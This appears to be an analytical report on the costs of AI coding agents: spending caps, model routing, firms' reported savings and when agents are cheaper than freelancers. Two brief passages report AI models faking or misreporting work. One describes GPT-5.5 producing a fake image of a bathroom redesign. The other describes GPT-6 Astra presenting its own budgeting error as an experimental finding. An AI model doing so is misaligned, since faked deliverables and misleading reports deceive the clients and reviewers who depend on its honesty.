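Requiring approval above a spending threshold lets a manager judge individual cases, but it takes time and delays work. A request that takes a developer and a manager 15 minutes each costs about $60, so the firm loses money by requiring approval for $50 of tokens. It loses more if the request goes to senior leaders, as Apple plans for teams limited to $25 a day. The cache for a half-finished session may also expire while the developer waits.

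Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, first warns heavy spenders, then requires approval, then moves them to a cheaper model, and rarely suspends anyone, according to LeadDev's *Cut AI-coding costs without slowing down* (2026), a promotional article by Larridin, a company that helps firms reduce AI bills. Moving developers to a cheaper model at least lets them keep working. Cutting off their access mid-month is likely to be unpopular, since METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI at all.

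### Cheaper models and shorter contexts

Besides capping spending, firms can lower the price of the same work through model routing. A router is software that sits between the coding tools and the vendors, estimates how hard each task is and sends it to the cheapest model likely to handle it. To build one, a firm needs to know which models can do which of its tasks. Uber tests models on thousands of its own past pull requests and repeats the comparison as new models come out.

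Changing the default model is a simpler form of the same idea. Uber's agents often hand parts of a job to subagents, which Uber now starts on a weaker model. Medisetty calls this the default with the greatest effect. One of Larridin's customers cut its costs by 20% by starting every task on GLM 5.3, a cheaper model, instead of Opus, while still letting engineers switch models.

AT&T reported that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% after it began using a router, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which the company's statement does not support.

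Whether a 2% drop in quality is worth accepting depends on what a failure costs. Suppose it means one more task in 50 goes wrong. On a session costing $5, routing saves $2.80, so a firm breaks even if each extra failure takes a senior developer 70 minutes to repair. On a session costing 61 cents, the median in *TraceLab*, routing saves 34 cents, so the firm comes out ahead only if the repair takes less than nine minutes. Routing therefore saves the most on expensive sessions, but those are often the hard tasks that cheap models handle worst. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* warns that using a cheaper model on complex work often raises the total cost of a task, because the model retries more and people have to correct it. Anthropic has an interest in giving this warning because it earns more from its larger models, but the warning agrees with Herbold's simulations.

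A router also has to choose a model at the start of a task, because vendors cache text separately for each model and a switch partway through means paying for the whole conversation again. Moving the example session from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 after its hundredth request would cost about 55 cents and pay off only after about 17 more requests.

Many savings come from sending less text, and Uber gives the most detailed account of these.

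- It summarises the conversation automatically at 400,000 tokens, even for models that accept a million.
- It sets the reasoning effort to medium unless the engineer changes it.
- It stopped loading the descriptions of every available tool at the start of each session. With more than 100 tools, those took up 50,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the model read them again at every step. In the example session on Opus 5.5, 60,000 extra tokens would add $1.49 to a $4.43 bill.
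- It lets agents run a database query through a short script that returns only the result. The smallest test query used 402 tokens instead of 903. A query on a wide table used 900 instead of 1.4 million, because the raw data no longer entered the conversation.

The coding tool can affect spending as much as the developer's habits do. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) describes a test by Berkeley researchers of 21 combinations of models and tools. The choice of tool hardly changed the success rate but changed the cost by up to a factor of five. Fable 5 succeeded on about 97% of tasks in all three tools, but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in a minimal open-source tool.

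Tidying code is a less certain way to save tokens. In a Thoughtworks test that Convective describes, splitting a 17,155-line file into modules cut the input tokens for one later change by 83%. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* found a far smaller typical saving, so the Thoughtworks file was probably an extreme case.

### How much have firms saved?

| Firm | What it changed | Reported saving | What it measured |
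|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Context, caching, effort and other settings | 34% per 1,000 requests, 52% per session | Live use of one model, compared with the peak |
| Databricks | Effort and lighter software around the model | About 50% | Internal benchmark of its engineers' code changes |
| Databricks | Model routing | More than 30% | Average cost per task, as Larridin reports it |
| AT&T | Model routing | Up to 56% | Some advanced tasks |
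| Coinbase | Caching and model routing | About half | Its AI bill, as Larridin reports it |

The second row comes from EconoTimes' *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half*, published on 4 December 2026. Databricks kept the same models and found comparable quality, so the saving did not depend on switching to a cheaper model. However, lower effort may do worse on problems harder than those in the benchmark, and Databricks benefits commercially from advice on governing AI.

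Uber's saving per session probably comes partly from cheaper sessions and partly from a change in who starts them. Automated agents start a growing share, and if their sessions are shorter than engineers' sessions, the average cost falls even if no session gets cheaper. Uber also measures the saving from its peak month, which makes it look larger than it would against a typical month.

Percentage savings from separate measures can't be added. A firm that cut 30% by routing and 50% by changing settings would save at most 65%, not 80%, because the second cut applies to a smaller bill.

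Gergely summarises interviews that Databricks held with engineers at Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. The firms saved the most with open models, which firms can run themselves or rent cheaply, followed by routing. Spending controls and shorter contexts saved far less. This suggests that a cap is a weak way to cut a normal bill, although the ranking is informal and comes from four firms that had all worked hard on costs.

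Firms may also spend what they save. Rogelberg cites Bain's estimate that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold. However, according to Ramp's data, AI spending in August 2026 fell by 10% among the 1% of businesses that spend the most.

### Whom does an equal cap stop?

A firm gets the most from a fixed token budget when the last dollar each developer spends produces the same value. An equal cap would achieve this if developers were alike, but their usage varies widely. According to Larridin, 91% of engineers at Coinbase never hit their caps, and the few who did were often among the most productive.

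The argument for stopping the few people who reach a limit is that extra spending brings diminishing returns. The JetBrains data suggest that at $1,500 a month, the next dollar buys only about 54 cents of work. If that is right, a firm gives up little by stopping people there.

But these are averages, and heavy users differ. Larridin sorted engineers on more than 100 teams by their skill with AI. For the most skilled, extra spending still increased output at $1,300 a week, while the returns of partial adopters halved above $600. An engineer spending $1,300 a week would have reached Uber's June cap early in the second week of the month, and would have had to change tools to continue. The finding needs caution because the article does not explain how Larridin measured skill, and rating people as skilled partly for their high output would have guaranteed the result.

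Suppose a firm caps token spending at $1,500 a month for each member of a ten-person team. Eight of them spend $200 a month, and the other two would each spend $4,000 without the cap. One of the two is moving an old system to a new platform, and the $2,500 of tokens above the cap would save 40 hours, worth $4,800 at $120 an hour. The other leaves agents running on vague instructions, and the $2,500 above the cap would save five hours, worth $600.

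| Policy | Tokens saved | Work lost | Time spent on approvals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal cap | $5,000 | $5,400 | $0 | −$400 |
| Cap, and a manager approves only the migration | $2,500 | $600 | $240 | $1,660 |
| Cap, and a manager approves everything | $0 | $0 | $240 | −$240 |

(The approvals take an hour of working time for each request.)

The equal cap loses money in this example, but it would save money overall if fewer than about 45% of the people it stopped were like the user doing the migration and the rest were like the careless one. Requiring a manager's approval does better only if the manager can tell the two apart, and the manager couldn't do that from the bill alone because it would be $4,000 for both.

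A cap could also lead employees to run the firm's code through personal accounts that the firm does not control, a risk the table doesn't show. Willison gets about $2,000 of tokens a month, at API rates, from two personal subscriptions that cost $200, so an employee who hits a cap has a cheap way around it.

### Telling waste from useful work

Session logs are the easiest evidence for a firm to check. Uber's dashboard checks each developer's sessions for 16 wasteful patterns, such as using an expensive model for a simple task or letting a cache expire, and calculates what each one costs. In one example, 433 sessions cost $4,162, with possible savings of $1,214, or 29%. A firm can remove this kind of waste without deciding whether the work was worth doing. If a heavy user's logs show a lot of it, the remedy is advice or a better default setting, and a higher cap would waste money.

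A firm cannot tell from logs whether clean, efficient sessions produced anything useful. It has to look at finished work, after accounting for reviews and repairs. Even then the selection effect remains, since heavy users who finish a lot may be productive developers regardless of how many tokens they use.

A firm could measure how much work its cap prevents by raising the cap for a randomly chosen half of the people who hit it, then comparing what the two halves finish over the following months. If the higher cap adds $1,000 of spending per person and an hour of work is worth about $120, it breaks even when each person gets 8.3 more hours of work done, after subtracting the added review time.

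Measuring a cap's effect on output is difficult because it requires many developers. The JetBrains data imply that doubling a developer's tokens raises output by about 10%. If monthly output typically varies between developers by half its average, a firm would need nearly 800 people at the cap to detect a gain that small in one month. If 9% of engineers reach the cap, as at Coinbase, the firm would need almost 9,000 engineers, more than Huxiu estimates Uber has. Using several months of data and comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output would considerably reduce the number needed.

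A smaller firm can use its approvals to get some evidence of whether extra tokens lead to useful work. It can ask for a sentence on what the tokens are for, grant most requests at first, and check three months later whether the work is in use. The evidence is weak because people ask when they are already optimistic, but it would distinguish the two developers in the example, since only one would have a finished migration to show.

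## When are tokens cheaper than a freelancer or contractor?

A firm that limits its token spending can still hire freelancers, whose work it buys one task at a time, much as it buys an agent's. By one estimate, tokens are much cheaper. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about three cents more on AI for every dollar less they spent on freelance marketplaces. Stevens works at Ramp, the corporate card company whose data on heavy AI spenders appeared earlier.

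Payment records don't show how good the work was or how many hours the firm's own staff spent on it. In software, those hours usually cost far more than the tokens.

### How Ramp arrived at three cents

Ramp can see most of what its customers buy because they use it to pay by card and bank transfer. Stevens followed thousands of these customers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He counted their payments to seven freelance marketplaces (Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal, PeoplePerHour, Arc, MarketerHire and Catalant) and to two AI vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sample included only firms that had paid a marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

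The freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI vendors' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 no longer paid any three years later.

Two trends can cross without one causing the other, so Stevens compared firms that had depended on freelancers to different degrees. His model, slightly simplified, is

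$$s_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \delta_t E_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

s is the share of firm i's spending that goes to marketplaces in quarter t, and E, the firm's exposure, is that share in the second quarter of 2022. α accounts for lasting differences between firms, γ accounts for anything that affected every firm in a given quarter, and ε is the unexplained remainder. δ measures the extra change among the more exposed firms. Stevens then re-estimated the model with the AI vendors' share as s and divided the second δ by the first to get the extra AI spending per dollar of lost freelance spending.

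Among the most exposed firms, the marketplaces' share fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed firms, and the AI vendors' share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens put the ratio at $0.03 per dollar. For the next group, the marketplaces' share fell by only 2 points and the ratio was $0.30, but this result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. He thinks the true ratio is between the two.

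### Why the ratio is a weak guide

The headline saving is less precise than it appears. Three cents on the dollar would make AI 33 times cheaper, but Stevens writes of a 20- to 25-fold saving, and dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, or 19-fold. For the next group, 30 cents on the dollar makes AI a little over three times cheaper. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary for a general audience, leads with the 25-fold figure.

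Across the whole sample, however, the marketplaces' share of spending fell by 0.52 points and the AI vendors' share rose by 2.85, so these firms added about $5.50 of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelancers. Most of that AI spending must have been for something else, and the three-cent estimate depends on whether the model correctly isolated the part that replaced freelancers.

The way the sample was chosen also guarantees some of the decline, because every firm in it was buying freelance work in early 2022. A firm that hired someone that spring for a single project counts as exposed, and its spending would have dropped with or without ChatGPT. Stevens reports a warning sign of this problem. The most exposed firms had significantly higher marketplace spending in late 2021 than in the baseline months. He correctly argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer,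 but over three years these firms also had plenty of other reasons to change how they bought work. Total marketplace spending did not start shrinking until the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

It is also unclear which firms were the most exposed. Stevens describes them as firms with at least 75% of their spending on marketplaces, which would make them very unusual in a sample where the average was under 1%. If he meant the top quarter of firms ranked by exposure, they are more ordinary. Ramp's customers are not typical either. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) say in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, a later paper on a larger set of Ramp customers, that their sample probably leans toward tech-forward firms and knowledge work.

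The three-cent figure is doubtful for programming for two reasons. Stevens did not separate freelance work by type, so we can't tell how much of the lost dollar had paid for code. MarketerHire supplies marketers and Toptal is best known for developers, while Upwork and Fiverr sell almost anything, including logos and blog posts. He also counted only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the figure too low, because a firm that replaced a freelance developer with Cursor or Copilot would appear to have cut its freelance bill and bought nothing. He left out Google and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to tell apart from their other sales.

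In these data, a firm that got the same work for 3% of the price looks the same as one that accepted worse work or gave up on the work altogether. Stevens acknowledges that he can't see the cost of running AI systems or of the engineers a firm hires to maintain them. He also can't see ordinary staff time. Suppose a firm replaces $1,000 of freelance work with $30 of tokens. If a senior developer costing $120 an hour spends eight hours briefing the model and fixing its output, the total cost is $990 and the firm saves only $10.

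### What else happened to freelance work

Other research supports the direction of the result, if not its size. Stevens summarises several studies of online marketplaces. In one, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large declines in job postings for writing, coding and image creation after the release of generative AI tools. Another found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills that go with AI, such as building chatbots or programming machine-learning systems, held steady or rose. The effect on programmers therefore depends on what they build. These studies measure postings and earnings but, unlike Ramp's data, don't track the buyers.

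Ramp explains that freelancers feel the effect first because a firm can let a contract expire with no severance and no HR process. That is plausible, but it also means that firms cut freelance budgets first whenever they need to save money, so a fall in freelance spending is weak evidence that AI was the reason.

Kharazian and colleagues linked AI payments to workforce records at 21,559 US firms, counting a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The third of adopters that spent most per employee grew their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years, compared with similar firms that had not yet adopted, and their engineering teams grew too. Lighter adopters showed no detectable change. Some work that once went to freelancers may therefore have gone to new employees instead of to a model, though the researchers don't draw that connection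 themselves. AI may not have caused the growth, because adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing.

### What an accepted piece of work costs

A firm can avoid most of these problems by pricing its own tasks. Let T be the tokens for one attempt, R the hours a senior developer spends briefing the agent and reviewing the result, w the cost of one of those hours, and p the chance that the firm accepts the work. If the firm keeps trying until it gets something acceptable, it needs 1/p attempts on average, and

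$$\text{cost per accepted piece} = \frac{T + wR}{p}$$

If each attempt by an agent uses $15 of tokens and one hour of senior staff time at $120, and 60% of attempts are accepted, an accepted result costs $225 on average. A contractor who takes ten hours at $70 charges $700, and an hour and a half of staff time for briefing, questions and review adds $180. The total is $880, about four times the agent's cost. But if each attempt takes four hours of senior time, the agent's cost rises to $825, only $55 less than the contractor's.

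Token prices have little effect on this total. Doubling them would add $25 to the $225, while one more hour of review would add $200. The $15 is also somewhat high, since it would cover three of the 100-request Claude Opus 5.5 sessions priced earlier.

| Senior hours per attempt | 16% accepted | 30% accepted | 60% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | $469 | $250 | $125 | $83 |
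| 1 hour | $844 | $450 | $225 | $150 |
| 2 hours | $1,594 | $850 | $425 | $283 |
| 4 hours | $3,094 | $1,650 | $825 | $550 |

(Every cell assumes $15 of tokens per attempt. The contractor costs $880.)

The formula assumes that an agent that fails a task has the same chance of success on the next attempt, but agents often fail the same task repeatedly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could keep paying for retries on a task from the second group without ever finishing it.

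A more realistic policy is to try the agent once and hire the contractor if it fails. If the contractor costs H, the expected cost is T + wR + (1 − p)H, which comes to $487 in the example with one hour of review and $847 with four. Trying the agent first pays whenever

$$T + wR < pH$$

and the retrying firm faces the same threshold. With H at $880 and p at 60%, the attempt can cost up to $528, which allows about 4.3 hours of senior time. With only one hour of review, the agent is worth trying even if it succeeds just 16% of the time.

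The firm can also repair a failed attempt. At 60% acceptance and one hour of review, a repair is cheaper than another try if it takes less than about 1.9 hours. Repairs that short are often possible with code, where the agent may have got the core of a change right but left out the tests.

### Are $120 and $70 the right rates?

The $120 is the low end of the earlier range for a senior US developer, which is based on government pay data. The $70 is less certain because freelance rates vary so much. The median US developer earns about $65 an hour in wages and costs an employer about $94 with benefits and payroll taxes. A US contractor's rate has to cover those extras too, so $70 would be cheap.

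Freelancers on global marketplaces often charge far less than the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced open-source maintainers for its 2025 trial. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance jobs, covers more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000 (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*), or about $23 an hour. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, gives an average of 28.9 hours per project, which works out to about $21 an hour. Those projects range from architecture to audio, and a specialist developer would charge more.

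| Contractor's hourly rate | Cost of a ten-hour job, with 1.5 hours of oversight | Senior time an agent can take and still be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $21 | $390 | 1.8 hours |
| $70 | $880 | 4.3 hours |
| $94 | $1,120 | 5.5 hours |
| $150 | $1,680 | 8.3 hours |

(The last column assumes $15 of tokens and 60% acceptance. Every contractor takes the same ten hours and delivers acceptable work, which is generous to the cheapest.)

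A firm that would otherwise pay US specialists can spend much more on supervising an agent before tokens lose their price advantage than a firm that uses low-cost freelancers for small, clear jobs. The reviewer's location also matters because it affects pay. For the same money, a firm whose senior developers cost $40 an hour can get three times as much checking as one whose senior developers cost $120.

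### How often do clients accept AI's work?

The acceptance rate is the least certain number in the formula, and the Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring it for paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the benchmark from 240 projects that 358 freelancers had done on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including software development, 3D modelling, architecture and video. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, close to the ten hours in the example. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. The automation rate is the share of projects where human judges decide the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

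*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from a better setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out.

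The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, because the judges had at first seen only 218 of its projects. The US government had restricted access to the model before it finished the rest. Even if all the missing projects had failed, the score would have been 14.6%.

The Center capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If every attempt had used its full budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 each on average. Actual spending was lower because the Center set the caps high enough that most projects would not reach them, but these figures exclude the cost of human checking. Under the try-first rule, a firm that could hire a freelancer for $600 should spend no more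 than $95, including review, on an attempt with a 15.8% chance of success.

Models probably do better than this average on software. The Center names coding among the kinds of work that would take a person hours and current models finish in minutes, though it publishes no separate score for software. The scores are also five months old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A 60% acceptance rate seems reasonable for well-specified programming jobs in late 2026, though it would be very optimistic for an animated advertisement.

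The length of a job is a poor guide to whether an AI agent can do it. Across the index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, yet they could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Since freelancers bill by the hour, firms save the most on long jobs that an agent can do, but they have to find those jobs by trial.

The client can't leave the acceptance decision to another model. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people on older models. On newer ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges passed 6.25%. So people would have rejected at least 65% of the work the AI judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a reviewer had to open the accompanying 3D model to catch the fake. Automated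 tests catch many faults in code, but the client still has to check whether the program does what they wanted.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR's time horizons are more encouraging for software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

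METR suggests reading these lengths as the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need, since the people it timed had little background on the task. This makes them well suited to a comparison with contractors. At $70 an hour, 27 hours of work costs $1,890, or $2,070 with the same oversight as before. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt uses $50 of tokens, the firm can spend about eight hours of senior time on each attempt before the contractor becomes cheaper.

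The tasks are cleaner than most paid work, though, because each comes with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. So if an agent succeeds on 50% of these tasks, a client would accept less than half of its work.

The length of METR's time horizons is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. It also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's numbers may well be too low.

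Models are weaker at tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched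 a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

A score of 82% doesn't mean the firm saves 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues stress that a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and that the criteria a model fails may be the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra once set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who skimmed that report would have missed the mistake. Even so, substitution tends to happen one kind of task at a time. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and now partly automates that task.

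Some users rate the models far higher. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Epoch's graders gave the same model 65%. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Epoch found the models better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests would not mean that AI had automated a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. This is a good reason not to apply the results to employees, but it matters less for freelancers, because firms hire them for self-contained tasks.

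### What the price leaves out

A freelancer on a fixed price bears the risk of failure, because the client can refuse to pay until the work is right. A firm using an agent pays for every attempt, including those it discards. A contractor also has a reputation to protect and can promise to fix defects for some months after delivery, whereas the senior developer who approves an agent's code is responsible for it. If one accepted piece in ten later needs an urgent fix of two to four senior hours, the average cost rises by $24 to $48. This is small beside a saving of $225, but a single fault in a payment system could cost more than a year of such savings, so a firm might reasonably pay a specialist for that work.

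Using either a contractor or an AI agent means letting an outsider see the code. A contractor signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets an account that the firm can close. With an agent, the firm has to check what the vendor stores and whether it trains models on that data. It also has to limit the agent's access, since an agent running on a developer's machine may be able to open files unrelated to the task. This setup takes time, but the firm does it once, while each new contractor needs a separate contract and access.

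On the first day, a contractor and an agent have much the same knowledge of the business, as METR's comparison with a new hire implies. After three months, the contractor knows which odd rules matter and whom to ask, while the agent has only the information that someone has written down and put in its context.

Vilas Boas and colleagues report that a one-person team using AI tools at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco cut direct staffing cost by more than 85%. The bank had planned 24 person-sprints (four people for six sprints), but the work took three, or 87.5% fewer. The saving doesn't account for the cost of the AI tools or the time of the people who checked the work before release, including an accessibility specialist who signed off features by hand.

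The bank accepted 90% of the AI's code without structural changes, far above the acceptance rates on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the engineer giving the instructions, who already knew the bank's systems and wrote detailed specifications with acceptance tests, limits on scope and a list of things the agent must not touch. A careful firm would give an outside contractor much the same document. When code needed rework, the usual cause was undocumented behaviour in an old system, which a contractor would have run into too.

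The engineer also split the work by how much judgment it needed. An autonomous agent handled infrastructure, connections between systems and other routine code, while the engineer closely supervised the agent writing the business rules. Many firms would otherwise outsource the routine code, and it may be the safest place to start replacing contractors. The savings were not immediate, because the first sprint went mostly on project setup and delivered no complete feature. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish because it had to wait for sign-offs and test windows, as it would have with an outsourcing firm.

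### When the contractor also uses AI

Contractors can buy the same tokens, so a firm is often choosing who will direct the agent. Suppose a contractor at $70 an hour runs the agent in the earlier example instead of a senior developer at $120, with the same $15 of tokens and 60% acceptance. If each attempt needs one hour of attention, the contractor charges about $142, and the firm's usual hour and a half of oversight brings the total to $322, compared with $225 in house. If each attempt needs four hours, the contractor charges $492 and the total is $672, compared with $825 in house. Hiring a contractor therefore makes most sense when the agent needs a lot of supervision, provided the contractor can judge its work as quickly as someone who knows the code.

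Who keeps the savings from AI depends on the contract. If AI cuts the time for a ten-hour job by 18%, as METR measured for its returning maintainers, an hourly contractor's bill falls from $700 to $574. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps the $126 until the client asks for new quotes. An hourly contractor loses income by working faster, while one on a fixed price gains from using an agent and from checking its output less carefully. A firm paying fixed prices should therefore specify tests and quality standards in the contract, and a firm paying by the hour should ask what tools the contractor uses. In longer outsourcing deals, pricing by the number of developers supplied makes less sense if each developer can run several agents.

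Freelance rates are likely to fall. In the research that Stevens summarises, freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings, and ChatGPT helped people from other fields move into programming tasks. Lower earnings don't necessarily mean lower hourly rates, but less demand and more competitors should push rates down. If the contractor in the example charged $50 an hour instead of $70, the job would cost $680, and the agent would be cheaper only if each attempt took less than 3.3 hours of senior time, down from 4.3.
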